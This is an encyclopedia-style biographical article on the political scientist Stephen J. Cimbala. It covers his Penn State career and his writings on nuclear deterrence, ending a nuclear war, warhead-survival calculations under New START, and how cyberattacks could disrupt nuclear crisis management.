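# Stephen J. Cimbala: career and writings on nuclear strategy, cyberwar and artificial intelligence

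## Education, university career and advisory work

Stephen J. Cimbala (born 1943) is an American political scientist who writes about nuclear strategy, which covers how states use nuclear weapons to prevent wars, how a crisis between nuclear powers might lead to war, and how leaders might stop a nuclear war after it had begun. He is Distinguished Professor of Political Science at Pennsylvania State University's Brandywine campus, outside Philadelphia, where he has worked since 1973. By his own estimate, he has written, edited or contributed to more than fifty books.

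Cyberwar and artificial intelligence matter to nuclear strategy because leaders learn of an attack and order a response through computers and communications links. In *Nuclear Deterrence and Cyber*, Cimbala placed nuclear weapons in an international system "defined not only by Hobbes but also by Jobs". States still face one another without a common ruler, as Thomas Hobbes described, but they now use the kind of technology that Steve Jobs sold. Cimbala argued that governments in such a world will have to decide and act faster, and that the faster they act, the more they will depend on networks that an enemy can attack. He edited a book on AI and national security in 1987, and since 1999 he has argued that information warfare (attacks on an opponent's information, networks or perceptions) could wreck the handling of a nuclear crisis.

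Nuclear deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening nuclear retaliation whose damage would outweigh anything the attacker could gain. Keith Payne, a former Pentagon official who co-founded the National Institute for Public Policy, a research institute in Virginia, traces the principle back millennia. In *Nuclear Deterrence In a New Era*, Payne (2018) describes an adversary as deterred when a threatened response leads it to decide against a provocation. A threat of nuclear retaliation is believable only if the state making it could still retaliate after a nuclear attack. Strategists call this ability a second-strike capability, and missile submarines are the usual example because they are hard to find.

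When both sides have such forces, neither gains by attacking first, even in a crisis. This condition, called first-strike stability, depends on leaders' beliefs as well as their weapons. Bunn (2026), in *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War*, lists among the motives for striking first a leader's belief that an enemy attack is already on its way. Stability also depends on nuclear command and control, the people, sensors, communications and procedures through which leaders detect an attack and order or withhold nuclear use. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* divides this work into managing forces, planning, monitoring the situation, deciding, and directing the forces. Missiles that survive an attack can't be used to retaliate if no order can reach them. The security scholar Robert Litwak therefore expects a first strike today to come in cyberspace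 or outer space, most likely against command and control, according to CISAC's *Strategic Stability during the Cold War and Beyond* (2026), the announcement of a talk at Stanford University.

### Education

Cimbala began studying journalism at Penn State's main campus, University Park, in 1961, expecting to become a sportswriter. In his senior year he took an elective in political science. In an interview that Penn State published for his fiftieth year at Brandywine, he recalled that an Australian professor came to the first lecture at eight in the morning, lit a cigarette, and paced for an hour, talking and writing on the blackboard. "It was the greatest stuff I had ever heard," Cimbala said. It was too late to change his major, so he took some more political science courses, finished his journalism degree in 1965 and began looking for a graduate school.

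He had told a similar story in 2018, in Penn State's *45 years at Brandywine*. In that version, he took the class to fill a general education requirement and jokingly called it a "wrong turn". The two versions need not conflict, since an elective can fill a requirement.

Cimbala also received his first military instruction at University Park. Penn State then required male students to serve in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps (ROTC), which taught them military history, operations and tactics. He and his classmates resented it, but he later called the experience "invaluable" in light of the career he chose.

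According to Penn State Brandywine's official biography, *Stephen Cimbala*, he earned a master's degree in political science at the University of Wisconsin–Madison in 1967 and a doctorate there in 1969. That year he became an assistant professor at the State University of New York at Stony Brook, where he taught for four years.

### Penn State since 1973

While at Stony Brook, he learned that Penn State Delaware County, as the Brandywine campus was then called, was looking for a chief academic officer. The university had founded the campus in 1967, and when Cimbala arrived in 1973 it had one building and no bachelor's programs. John Vairo, the founding head of the campus, hired him and told him to put quality first. As Cimbala remembered his instructions, efficient management mattered, but the campus was "an academic institution, not a retail business".

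As chief academic officer, Cimbala ran the teaching side of the campus from 1973 to 1981 and again for an interim year in 1987–88. He was responsible for faculty hiring, promotion, tenure and pay, for developing and evaluating programs, and for relations with the deans and department heads at University Park. He held a faculty rank throughout. The encyclopedia.com entry *Cimbala, Stephen J* lists him as an associate professor from 1973, with a visiting post at Ohio State University in 1976.

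He left administration to do research. In the anniversary interview, he said that the job was teaching him a lot but "I couldn't get any research done", and that he was losing touch with his field. He also felt that after eight years he had gained most of what he could from the position. His publication record is consistent with this account, as the encyclopedia.com list shows no books before 1984 and 22 by the end of 1990, including those he edited. Penn State made him a full professor in 1986 and a Distinguished Professor, a title above full professor, in 2000.

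The campus opened its first residence hall in 2017 and had grown to about 1,400 students by 2018, but it was still small enough that professors in unrelated subjects dealt with one another all the time. Cimbala counts this as an advantage. He said that it seldom happens on a larger campus and that at Brandywine it has forced him to spend less time "in my own stovepipe". Penn State reported that the historian Julie Gallagher, his neighbor in the corridor, spoke at a campus reception for him in September 2023. She said their conversations about politics and women's rights had made her late for dinner on more than a few nights.

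He very probably still holds the post in late 2026. The latest dated evidence is the author's note to *Beyond New START*, which he published in Global Security Review on April 14, 2026. The note gives his title in the present tense, and the undated campus biography lists the same title and an office. Neither page shows whether he was teaching in the autumn.

### Teaching

His courses have covered international relations, comparative politics, national security policy, US intelligence and political thought. He has taught other courses jointly with professors of philosophy and communications. He belongs to the American Studies faculty and to Penn State's graduate faculty. In 2023, aged about eighty, he was preparing a course on US military history that the campus had never offered and working on the sixth edition of a national security textbook. The National Institute for Public Policy (2024)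 reviewed *US National Security*, a book he wrote with John Allen Williams and Sam C. Sarkesian. Penn State has given him its Eisenhower Award for Distinguished Teaching, but the official biographies don't give the year.

Cimbala thinks his students are more mature than he was at their age, and he credits the tools they grew up with. But he also thinks they take whatever a phone or tablet gives them as the whole answer and see no reason to dig deeper. He said that history and political science are "all about context", and that students who are ready to go "boom, boom, boom" to the answer are hard to slow down. He offered no data for this impression, and he mentioned smartphones and iPads but not AI chatbots.

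He has tried to supply some of the context by bringing in speakers, including Vitaly Churkin, who was later Russia's ambassador to the United Nations from 2006 until his death in 2017. Another speaker, in the 1980s, came from the Soviet consulate, and Cimbala remembered him as a very nice man and a very good speaker. The following week, two FBI agents visited Cimbala and asked whether he knew the man worked for the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service. The campus still has a photograph of the man speaking in front of a large ROTC advertisement.

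### Consulting, fellowships and editorial boards

According to his official biography, Cimbala has consulted for "a number of U.S. government agencies and defense contractors", but it gives no names, dates or subjects. The Joint Air Power Competence Centre, a NATO-accredited center in Germany that has published an article of his, repeats the sentence almost word for word in *Prof. Stephen J. Cimbala* (2024), so this profile is not independent confirmation. These descriptions are too general to show what influence, if any, he had on policy.

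His dealings with military colleges are better documented. Penn State's anniversary interview lists the Army, Naval and Air war colleges, which train officers for senior rank, as well as the Marine Corps University at Quantico, the military academy at West Point and US Special Operations Command in Tampa. He lectured, gave papers or took part in seminars and conferences at these places, but the interview does not specify which he did at each.

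He is also a senior fellow at the National Institute for Deterrence Studies, a position mentioned in both the 2023 interview and the April 2026 author's note. He writes short pieces on current events for the institute's *Global Security Review*. Its page *Topic:Stephen Cimbala* collects several from December 2024 to July 2025, on topics including the American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites and the prospects for arms control. The two pieces from 2025 carry a note that the views are his own.

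The biographies list him on the editorial boards of "various professional journals" without naming them. One is the National Institute for Public Policy's *Journal of Policy & Strategy* (2022), which listed him on its editorial advisory board in August 2022 and in its March 2025 issue. The board also includes people who have run American nuclear forces, such as Kevin Chilton, a retired general who commanded US Strategic Command.

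Cimbala described his position between the university and the military at a symposium on teaching deterrence in January 2022. Payne's institute hosted it and published the remarks as *Deterrence Education and National Security* (2022). Cimbala said that political science departments were closely interested in nuclear deterrence and arms control during the Cold War, and that many of their ideas ended up in government documents. Afterwards, he said, the subject became "a fugitive enterprise". The government turned its attention to the war on terror, relations with Russia and China looked harmonious, and scholars who still studied nuclear matters focused mostly on stopping the spread of the weapons. Russian and Chinese assertiveness revived the government's interest in the 2010s, but most academics stayed indifferent. He blamed postmodern thinking in the social sciences and humanities, which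 he said treated defense studies as outdated or even dangerous. One of his former supervisors, though not particularly hostile, admitted that she found his research "creepy".

Other speakers at the event gave figures supporting the first part of this claim. Curtis McGiffin of the Air Force Institute of Technology cited a 2016 survey of college-age Americans in which 9 percent had learned about deterrence in college. Mark Mattox of the National Defense University reported that fewer than a tenth of its graduating students completed the concentration in weapons of mass destruction. These figures show that few people study the subject, but not why. Cimbala's case against postmodernism rests on his own experience, which he described to a panel that shared his concern.

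In the same remarks he proposed five subjects on which soldiers and scholars could work together: the interaction of humans and machines, missile defense, nuclear command and control, cyberwar, and space. On command and control, he discussed a dispute from Donald Trump's first presidency, when critics in Congress and elsewhere objected that the president alone can authorize a nuclear attack and proposed requiring the agreement of members of Congress or the cabinet. Cimbala thought they overstated the danger. He argued that a president who insisted on a senseless first strike would meet resistance within the chain of command, and that the vice president and cabinet could invoke the 25th Amendment, which lets them remove a president's powers, or Congress could turn to impeachment. He thought it more likely that military advisers would favor using nuclear weapons and the president would balk.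 The procedures date from the early Cold War, and their designers saw the president as a check on military commanders.

A president can give a launch order in minutes, but impeachment takes weeks at best, and even the 25th Amendment requires the vice president and a cabinet majority to confer and agree. If the order came without warning, only the first of Cimbala's checks could work quickly enough, and only if officers were willing to refuse.

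## Books on nuclear war, deterrence and Russia

One of Cimbala's earliest subjects was whether a nuclear order would reach the people who had to carry it out. He took it up in the early 1980s, while studying what the United States could do if deterrence failed and a nuclear war with the Soviet Union began. After the Cold War, he asked how much of that thinking still applied. Since 2000, he has written mainly about Russia, arms control and the size of nuclear arsenals.

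### Fighting and ending a nuclear war

For much of the Cold War, American officials relied on mutual assured destruction, the prospect that each side could destroy the other's society even after absorbing a first strike. Critics argued that Soviet leaders might doubt that any president would answer a limited attack by destroying Soviet cities, because the United States would lose its own cities in return. In 1974 the Nixon administration announced plans for smaller, selective nuclear strikes. The Carter administration later developed them into what it called a countervailing strategy.

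Cimbala thought the United States had announced a strategy for limited nuclear war that it couldn't carry out. In *War-Fighting Deterrence* (1983), an article for the Air Force's professional journal, he set out what a government would need to convince others it could fight such a war. Its command and control had to survive an attack, and its choice of targets had to serve a political aim. It also needed some protection for its people, through missile defense and civil defense, and a plan for ending the war before both sides turned to destroying cities. He judged that the Carter administration had provided for few of these requirements.

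The requirements also conflicted, most clearly in the choice of targets. If the United States struck the Soviet population and economy, the Soviets could strike American cities with submarines they had held back. Strikes on the Soviet leadership would threaten what Soviet leaders valued most, but might also kill the only people who could agree to stop fighting. Strikes on nuclear forces best fitted the idea of a controlled war, but these too would cripple part of the command, because Soviet military leaders and command centers were close together.

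Cimbala wanted the government to define victory and defeat in advance, including the terms on which the United States would surrender. Without such definitions, he wrote, "we have no strategy". He gave the example of Japan in 1945, which he believed had wrongly taken the Allied terms to mean the removal of the emperor. He thought a clearer statement of Allied aims might have ended the war without the atomic bombings, though he acknowledged other reasons for dropping the bombs. The example is weaker than he made it sound, because historians still disagree about whether Japan would have surrendered in time on softer terms.

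Supporters of mutual assured destruction tended to assume that nobody could stop a nuclear war, because the fighting would cut communications between the two governments. Cimbala examined that problem in *U.S. Strategic C3I* (Air University Review, 1984), where C3I stands for command, control, communications and intelligence. Satellites would give at most thirty minutes' warning of a Soviet missile attack, and the first report would be too vague to justify much more than an alert. If the president waited for a clearer picture, missiles from submarines might hit the command system before any order went out, but an immediate reply might be a response to a false warning.

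Ending a war would be harder still. Leaders would have to know what damage each side had suffered and which forces remained. They would have to get an offer to the enemy that it believed came from someone in charge, and their own forces would have to receive the order to stop and obey it. Cimbala wrote that if submarine and bomber commanders could not tell who was leading the country, they would take over the political decisions by default. The president's emergency command aircraft was in Indiana and would first have to meet the president, and no airborne command post could stay in the air for long. He also saw little sign in Soviet doctrine that Moscow would try to negotiate. An attack that killed the enemy's leaders and cut their communications could therefore leave nobody able to surrender.

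Cimbala was wary of the obvious remedy, a sturdier command system. He distinguished "survivable" systems, which could still pass a launch order after the first attack, from "enduring" ones, which could go on assessing damage and directing forces through a long war. Enduring systems were expensive, and he feared they would give leaders false confidence that they could fight a long nuclear war. The systems might even make such a war harder to control and end by raising expectations they could not meet. He also wrote in 1983 that the better the United States met his four requirements, the more Europeans would suspect it of planning a nuclear war confined to Europe. He returned to the point in a second article for Air University Review in 1984.

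Between 1986 and 1992, Cimbala wrote or edited six books on ending wars, according to the encyclopedia.com entry *Cimbala, Stephen J*. The first was *Strategic War Termination* (1986). He edited *Ending a Nuclear War* (1988) with Joseph Douglass, a specialist on Soviet nuclear strategy. Nobody can test the ideas in these books, because no war between nuclear powers has involved the use of nuclear weapons. Nearly forty years after Cimbala's first articles on the subject, *Russo-American Strategic Nuclear Arms Control* (2023), which he wrote with Lowther, gave much the same conditions for stopping a nuclear war. Communications must still work after an attack, and leaders on both sides must want to spare their societies more suffering. Cimbala and Lowther wrote that this can happen, but that history is "not reassuring."

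### Clausewitz and military persuasion

That pessimism comes partly from Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian general whose *On War* was published after his death in 1831. Clausewitz reasoned that war has no limit in theory, because each side's effort forces the other to do more. Real wars usually stop short of the extreme because governments fight for political aims that are worth only so much to them, and because what Clausewitz called friction (accidents, exhaustion and bad information) slows everything down.

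In *Clausewitz and Escalation* (1991), Cimbala applied these ideas to nuclear strategy, with chapters on how hard to push an opponent and on deception, uncertainty and intelligence. He and Lowther cited the book in 2023 for the claim that war naturally tends to expand. Clausewitz also thought that policy holds war back. In a nuclear war, friction would no longer help limit the fighting. A missile in flight doesn't tire and nobody can recall it, while the telephones and radios that leaders need for a ceasefire break easily, so friction would do more to prevent leaders from ending the war than from fighting it.

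*Military Persuasion: Deterrence and Provocation in Crisis and War* (1994) deals with the stage before that. Its subject is the use of armed force, or the threat of it, to influence an opponent's decisions. The same act can deter or provoke. A government that sends its missile submarines to sea in a crisis makes them harder to destroy, which should discourage an attack. But the other side may see the submarines leave and conclude that it is about to be attacked. Limited nuclear strikes raise the same problem much more severely, since they are supposed to send a message as well as do damage, and the enemy may misread it.

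In *The Past and Future of Nuclear Deterrence* (1998), Cimbala extended his study of these Cold War ideas to the period after the Soviet Union collapsed. Russia had inherited the Soviet nuclear weapons, and he found that the United States and Russia were still sizing their arsenals against each other long after the political reason for doing so had gone.

### Russia and the arithmetic of retaliation

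Cimbala edited collections on the Russian military that Penn State Brandywine dates to 2001 and 2014. His own view of Russia is clearest in his articles. In *Nuclear Arms Control*, Cimbala (2017) wrote that Russia's conventional forces were much weaker than NATO's and that it relied on nuclear weapons to compensate. He thought this would not work for long, because using nuclear weapons to win battles would cause unacceptable destruction. Some Russians believed that a small nuclear strike could make NATO back down in a war Russia was losing, an idea Cimbala called "military doublethink".

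The war in Ukraine led him to pay more attention to nuclear threats. Putin repeatedly hinted at nuclear use after the 2022 invasion, and Cimbala and Lowther wrote that nuclear weapons "can be employed without being detonated". They saw the threats as part of a pressure campaign that also included conventional force and propaganda. This is compatible with the view that nuclear weapons are useless on the battlefield, since they can still frighten people.

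The 2017 article also contains the calculation that Cimbala has used, in various forms, to judge how many weapons are enough. It compares the American and Russian forces under New START, which allowed each country 1,550 deployed long-range warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. The model, which came from the analyst James Scouras, starts with the deployed warheads and removes those that are out of service, and then those that are not ready to fire. A country that launches on warning fires before the enemy's missiles land, so the model subtracts losses on the ground only if the country rides out the attack. Finally, it subtracts the warheads that are fired but never reach their targets.

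The hardest case is a peacetime attack that the victim absorbs before retaliating. For the United States, Cimbala started with 1,532 warheads: 420 on land-based missiles, 1,064 on submarines and 48 counted for bombers. Of these, 1,421 were available and 1,062 were on alert, including only about two-thirds of the available submarine warheads and none of the bomber warheads. The attack left 42 of the 420 land-based warheads and all 642 submarine warheads that were on alert, a total of 684. About a tenth of those failed to arrive, leaving 615.

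Russia came out far worse. It started with 1,258 warheads, but only 657 were on alert, and 542 of these were on land-based missiles, which are easier to hit. After the attack, 112 warheads were left, and 101 of them arrived in retaliation. The table gives the number that arrived in this case and three others, under the New START limit and under a much lower limit of 500.

| Alert level and launch policy | US, limit of 1,550 | Russia, limit of 1,550 | US, limit of 500 | Russia, limit of 500 |
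|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full alert, launch on warning | 1,275 | 1,062 | 411 | 424 |
| Full alert, ride out the attack | 911 | 607 | 293 | 213 |
| Day-to-day alert, launch on warning | 955 | 591 | 286 | 262 |
| Day-to-day alert, ride out the attack | 615 | 101 | 192 | 39 |

Cimbala compared these numbers with a standard from McGeorge Bundy, a former White House national security adviser, who had written that ten bombs on ten cities would be a "disaster beyond history". Even the smallest figure, 39, is more than enough for such a disaster. Cimbala also wrote that a limit of 500 would leave either side several hundred warheads under plausible conditions. His figures support this for Russia only if it had raised its alert level or launched on warning.

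The Russian column also shows a danger that can't be seen from the total number of warheads. In peacetime, Russia could retaliate with almost six times as many warheads if it launched on warning as it could if it rode out the attack. Putting its forces on full alert would help about as much, even if it then rode out the attack. So in a crisis Russian leaders would have strong reasons to raise the alert and to trust an early warning, and the United States might take the higher alert for preparations to attack. These figures illustrate the problem discussed in *Military Persuasion*.

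Cimbala recommended that the two countries extend New START and then discuss further cuts. He thought a limit of 1,000 was politically feasible, but that 500 would require other nuclear states to join the talks. He also wanted more openness about short-range nuclear weapons, because he considered their first use more likely than a deliberate first strike with long-range ones.

The calculation doesn't tie the damage to the size of the attack. A tenth of American land-based missiles survive whether Russia has 1,258 warheads or 500. In a later article, Cimbala and Lowther assumed that an attacker would need two warheads for each missile silo. Russia would then need 840 warheads for the 420 American silos in this example, but it had only 657 on alert in peacetime. It would have to ready more before attacking, and the United States might notice. The bomber figures are also artificial, because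 New START counted each bomber as one warhead however many it could carry.

The model's largest omission is the possibility that orders will not get through, a problem Cimbala wrote about in 1984. Cimbala and Lowther acknowledged this in 2023, when they ran a version of the model and found that forces within the New START limits could retaliate adequately in all four cases. They wrote that the survival of command and control was a more serious problem, and that it depended on people who would have to keep working while their country was being destroyed. They also noted that the surviving warheads might be too few for leaders who wanted to do more than destroy cities, such as hitting selected military targets while trying to keep the war limited.

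A reviewer in Strategic Studies Quarterly, an Air Force journal that also published Cimbala's 2017 article, praised *Nuclear Weapons in the Information Age* (2012) for setting out the arguments for modernization, arms control and abolition without favoring any of them. The reviewer noted that Cimbala supported "limited deterrence" in the last chapter, using graphs and data, but regretted that the book was finished before Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and so did not cover the hostility that followed. That hostility was important for a book about arms control, though Cimbala could hardly have foreseen it.

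### The case for new weapons

Although Cimbala favored cuts, he also wanted the United States to replace its old weapons. With Adam Lowther, a cofounder of the National Institute for Deterrence Studies, he edited *Defending the Arsenal: Why America's Nuclear Modernization Still Matters* (2017). The two positions can be compatible, because a country with fewer weapons has more reason to make sure they work.

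He was more cautious about new kinds of weapon. In *The Trump Nuclear Posture Review*, Cimbala (2018) examined the first Trump administration's statement of nuclear policy, which proposed a low-yield warhead for submarine missiles and a new nuclear cruise missile for the Navy. The administration argued that smaller weapons would make its threats more believable and nuclear war less likely. Cimbala quoted Lawrence Korb, a former Pentagon official, who objected that once some of the Navy's cruise missiles carried nuclear warheads, Russia would have to assume that all of them did. Cimbala himself thought politics would matter more than the size of the warhead, and that nobody could know beforehand whether an enemy would take a small strike as an attempt to bargain or as the start of something larger. He also complained that the administration had given little attention to arms control and almost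 none to the risk of accidental war.

His fullest defense of modernization concerns the Sentinel, the Air Force's planned replacement for its aging Minuteman III missile. In *Nuclear Modernization and the Sentinel ICBM* (2022), Cimbala and Lowther used a model by James Tritten to compare four American forces, including one with no land-based missiles. All four could retaliate against cities and support some flexible targeting, but none could give the United States the upper hand at every stage of a nuclear war.

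The result seemed to count against the Sentinel, because the force without land-based missiles appeared to have more warheads left for retaliation than the full force did. Cimbala and Lowther called this misleading. They argued that an enemy would need about 900 warheads to destroy the land-based missiles and their control centers, but fewer than 100 to destroy the bombers and the submarines in port. The land-based missiles therefore protect the country mainly by forcing an enemy to launch a far larger attack. Opponents reply that a president would be tempted to fire missiles in known locations before they are lost. Cimbala and Lowther answered that a president has no need to hurry, because an enemy hoping to escape retaliation would have to attack the land-based missiles, the submarines and the bombers all at once. That answer is fair, but it depends most on the submarines, which they called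 the hardest of the three to destroy.

Cimbala and Lowther also suggested putting some of the missiles on trucks or trains. This was a change for Cimbala, who in 1984 had called the search for safer ways to base American missiles "vain" because he thought a Soviet attack on them improbable. By 2022 Russian missiles were far more accurate, and he and Lowther wanted the government to reconsider mobile basing. When they added mobile missiles to their model, many more missiles survived, but neither country could escape retaliation with or without them.

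### Three nuclear powers without a treaty

China was the other reason Cimbala's older calculations needed revision. The Pentagon reported in 2023 that China might have tripled its nuclear arsenal since 2020. Cimbala's *The indelicate balance of terror* (2023) is about deterrence among three nuclear superpowers. Its title adapts that of a famous 1959 article in which the strategist Albert Wohlstetter warned that a second-strike capability was hard to maintain. The present dangers Cimbala listed included competition in space and cyberspace, new technologies such as artificial intelligence, and the possible spread of nuclear weapons to states unhappy with the international order.

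A third large arsenal also makes it harder to agree on limits. Two countries can agree to equal numbers and each feel safe. With three, each may fear that the other two will act together and want as many warheads as both combined, which is impossible for all three at once. Cimbala and Lowther also saw more immediate obstacles. China might refuse to negotiate until it had built a larger force, and its leaders were not used to the inspections and data exchanges that American and Russian officials had accepted for decades.

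In 2021 the United States and Russia extended New START, the treaty at the center of Cimbala's calculations, as he had recommended, but Russia suspended its participation in February 2023. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* reports that Putin offered to observe the treaty's limits for another year, and that Trump said the proposal "sounds like a good idea to me" but apparently never answered it. The treaty expired on February 5, 2026. Woolf (2026) points out in *Nuclear Norms in an Era of Renewed Nuclear Competition* that this left the two countries without any legally binding limits on their nuclear forces.

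Cimbala's method doesn't need a treaty, since anyone can rerun the calculation with larger numbers. But the calculation starts with the number of deployed warheads. New START capped that number, and its inspections and data exchanges showed each government how many warheads the other had deployed. Without those checks, the number has become much harder to know, because satellites are poor at counting the warheads inside a missile.

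## How cyberwar could upset a nuclear crisis

Governments have almost no experience handling a nuclear crisis while hackers attack their networks. Nearly everything they know about managing nuclear crises comes from confrontations such as the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when armed forces depended far less on computers. In *Nuclear-Crisis Management and Cyber War* (2022), Cimbala wrote that the rule book for a crisis under these new conditions "remains to be written".

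He had first made the argument in *Nuclear Crisis Management and Information Warfare* (1999). Many military analysts then saw nuclear weapons as the past and computer-guided conventional weapons as the future, and assumed that the two had little to do with each other. Cimbala thought both might be involved in the same crisis. He saw good reasons to attack the command networks of an enemy without nuclear weapons, but a nuclear-armed enemy might respond to the same attack by using its weapons before it lost them. "What do we think the Russians will do when their bunkers go bonkers?" he asked. He had some evidence that Russians were thinking about this. V. I. Tsymbal, a Russian, had told a Moscow conference in 1995 that his country kept the right to answer a strategic information attack with nuclear weapons.

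### What leaders need in a crisis

In nuclear crisis management, leaders try to settle a confrontation between nuclear powers without war and without giving up vital interests. Cimbala, who relied heavily on the political scientist Alexander George, set four requirements for it and repeated them almost word for word from 1999 to 2022. The two sides must communicate clearly, leaders must have time to decide, each side must leave the other a way out, and each must judge the other's intentions and forces accurately. He argued that a cyberattack could prevent the two sides from meeting any of these requirements.

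To show how an attack could spoil communication, Cimbala imagined that one side had hidden a worm, a type of hostile program, in the other's network. During the crisis the worm destroys or changes information. One government means to say that it will stand firm, but the other takes the message as a sign of yielding and presses on until it meets unexpected resistance. The example is a little contrived, because governments also send signals through speeches, ambassadors and troop movements, and one altered message would have to agree with all the others.

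Confusion within a single government is more plausible. Leaders may have given commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons under a few strict conditions. If an attack cuts the communication links between them, the leaders may not know that a commander thinks those conditions apply. Cimbala wrote that officers on a Cold War American missile submarine might have decided together to launch if they were under attack and out of contact. He had worried about the same links in 1984, when Soviet missiles were the main threat to them.

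Leaders who are short of time can start to treat a deadline as the goal. Cimbala's example is July 1914, when leaders in Berlin, Vienna and St. Petersburg believed they would lose a war unless they mobilized at once, and their timetables left little room to slow down. Haste also makes a warning system more likely to miss a real attack or report one that isn't happening. Bruce Blair, an expert on nuclear command whom Cimbala often quoted, thought both errors became more common in a crisis.

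A cyberattack would add to this pressure even if no missile was on its way. Leaders who found false data in their command system would not know how much longer they could control their forces, and might think they had minutes to decide when they had hours. The danger is greatest for a country that plans to launch on warning, because its plan leaves little time to discover a mistake.

An opponent who faces public humiliation has little reason to settle, so each side needs to offer the other a face-saving way to retreat. Cimbala expected officials whose networks were full of useless information to have difficulty devising one. They would ask poor questions, get poor answers and fall back on procedures written in advance. Many of those procedures are military, such as raising the alert level, and may frighten the opponent further.

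Accurate perception is hard even when nobody interferes, because an alert meant to deter can look like preparation for an attack. Cimbala had raised this problem in *Military Persuasion*. The government that orders the alert may not fully understand it either. George pointed out that a crisis brings many standing orders into effect, and that leaders can't know them all. Some of these orders give forces in dangerous places more freedom to shoot.

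Cyberattacks make it harder for leaders to tell what is happening, because a network failure can have several causes. A screen in a warning center might go blank because of a broken part, spying software that caused damage by accident, or an enemy trying to disable the warning system before the enemy's missiles arrive. In *Nuclear deterrence and cyber warfare* (2017), Cimbala wrote that future plans for a nuclear strike might well begin with a wave of cyberattacks. Leaders who expected this could take a network failure for the start of a war and launch their own missiles while they still could.

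Accidents have already produced convincing false alarms. In *Thermonuclear Cyberwar* (2016), the political scientists Erik Gartzke and Jon Lindsay mention that someone once mistakenly loaded a training tape of a nuclear war into a live American warning system. The staff discovered the error in time. Gartzke and Lindsay reason that an attacker could in principle cause such a false alarm deliberately. But the attacker would need excellent intelligence and careful planning, and the staff might again discover the problem.

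### The Cuban missile crisis

Cimbala's main example is the thirteen days in October 1962 when John F. Kennedy and his advisers considered how to respond to the Soviet missiles in Cuba. Several advisers argued throughout for an air strike and invasion. Kennedy ran the discussions so that other options came up, and Cimbala thought Kennedy might well have chosen the air strike with less time.

The extra days also let Kennedy and his advisers look at the crisis from the Soviet side. They decided that humiliating the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would only make him less willing to settle. Kennedy therefore publicly promised not to attack Cuba and privately agreed to remove American Jupiter missiles from NATO allies' territory.

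At the worst moment of the Cuban missile crisis, an American U-2 spy plane went off course and entered Soviet airspace. Both countries sent up fighters. Khrushchev later told Kennedy that Soviet air defenses might have mistaken the plane for a bomber, or thought it was taking a last look at targets before an attack. The Soviet leadership gave the United States the benefit of the doubt, and American fighters escorted the plane back to Alaska. Cimbala was not certain why nobody had canceled the flight, but he suspected that senior officials had not realized how dangerous a routine mission had become and so had never sent word down the chain of command.

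Cimbala used the flight, which involved no cyberattack, to show what an ordinary misunderstanding can do. A cyberattack could have made things worse. If one had disabled Soviet radar screens an hour before the plane appeared, Soviet officers would have had two signs of an attack instead of one, and less information to rule it out. In *Nuclear Crisis Management and "Cyberwar"* (2011), Cimbala also asked readers to imagine a "NikiLeaks" in 1962, an equivalent of WikiLeaks that published the two governments' secrets. He did not develop the idea, but Kennedy wanted the promise about the Jupiters kept secret, and a leak might have ruined the settlement.

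### What he added after 1999

By 2011, the Stuxnet worm had wrecked centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant, and many people assumed that Israel, the United States or both had made it. Cimbala asked what would happen if an unknown attacker tried the same thing when a nuclear-armed Iran was in a crisis with Israel. The attacker might be a terrorist group, a criminal gang or a third country that wanted the two to fight. In *Nuclear Deterrence in Cyber-ia*, published in 2016, he added that an outsider might fake an American or Russian message, or even set off a false launch command. He also noted that nobody knew how well other nuclear states had protected their systems. But he wrote that "human beings remain in charge" and could manage a crisis well if they remembered their own fallibility.

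Cimbala came to believe that arms control had made the cyber danger worse. In 2014 he argued that Cold War arsenals included so many spare weapons that fairly simple warning and command systems were good enough. With fewer weapons, a country has more to fear from an attack that disables some of them. This conclusion was awkward for a supporter of cuts, but he still thought they were good for other reasons.

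Cimbala had tried to estimate the effect in *Chasing Its Tail* (2012), using Tritten's model of a nuclear exchange. He assumed that a cyberattack would disable as many of the victim's weapons as the missile attack did. With 1,000 deployed warheads on each side, in peacetime and with no launch on warning, the cyberattack cut the number available for retaliation from 219 to 98 for Russia and from 221 to 105 for the United States. With 500 on each side, Russia had 56 left and the United States had 62, still enough to destroy dozens of cities. But the results depend on an assumption he could not check, and he doubted that anyone could work out how cyber and nuclear attacks would combine. As in his work of the 1980s, he was more concerned about how to end a war with an enemy that was "brain dead" but still armed.

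In the same article, Cimbala suggested that the United States and Russia might plan to retaliate against each other's information systems and infrastructure, including parts of their warning and command networks, instead of against missiles or cities. He admitted that a government afraid for its networks might then decide to strike first. The proposal is hard to reconcile with the rest of his work on the subject. In 2011 he had written that crippling a nuclear-armed opponent's command system might be self-defeating, and he repeated this in 2018.

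By then he had also relaxed some of his requirements. In *Nuclear Crisis Management and Deterrence* (2018), he allowed that vague messages are sometimes useful, that both sides may lack a graceful way out, and that a government can sometimes end a crisis on favorable terms by appearing willing to fight. He also discussed reports that the United States had used cyberattacks to sabotage North Korean missile launches. He asked whether a country that discovered such an attack during a crisis would back down or fire its remaining missiles, but didn't answer.

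Reviewers of a draft of that article asked why leaders who wanted to avoid a war would order cyberattacks in the middle of a crisis, when it would make more sense to save them for a first strike. Cimbala accepted the logic but replied that leaders might use the attacks to bargain, for example by making the other side doubt its own missiles. This answer has a flaw, because an opponent has to know about the sabotage before it can lose confidence in its missiles, and once it knows, it can start repairing them. His better answer is probably one he gave elsewhere in the article, that malware planted long before a crisis might activate when nobody intended it to.

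### Weapons to show and weapons to hide

A nuclear weapon deters only if the opponent knows about it, but cyber weapons usually have to stay secret to work. Cimbala came close to this point in 2011, when he asked why governments don't stop their cyber operations during a crisis. He answered that they have two "somewhat opposed" tasks. They want to get inside the enemy's networks to find out whether it is about to use nuclear weapons, and to stop it if they can, but they also want to convince the enemy that they would rather calm things down. If the enemy discovers the intrusion, it has little reason to believe them.

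Gartzke and Lindsay drew this contrast and explained it with the bargaining theory of war. Because war harms both sides, two governments would normally both do better to agree on roughly the outcome a war would produce. They may fail to agree if they disagree about who would win. Nuclear weapons reduce uncertainty about the outcome, since a country can display its missiles without making them much easier to stop. Cyber weapons increase that uncertainty because a threat specific enough to be believable also reveals what the target needs to fix. Stuxnet, which took years to develop, was of little use within weeks of its discovery.

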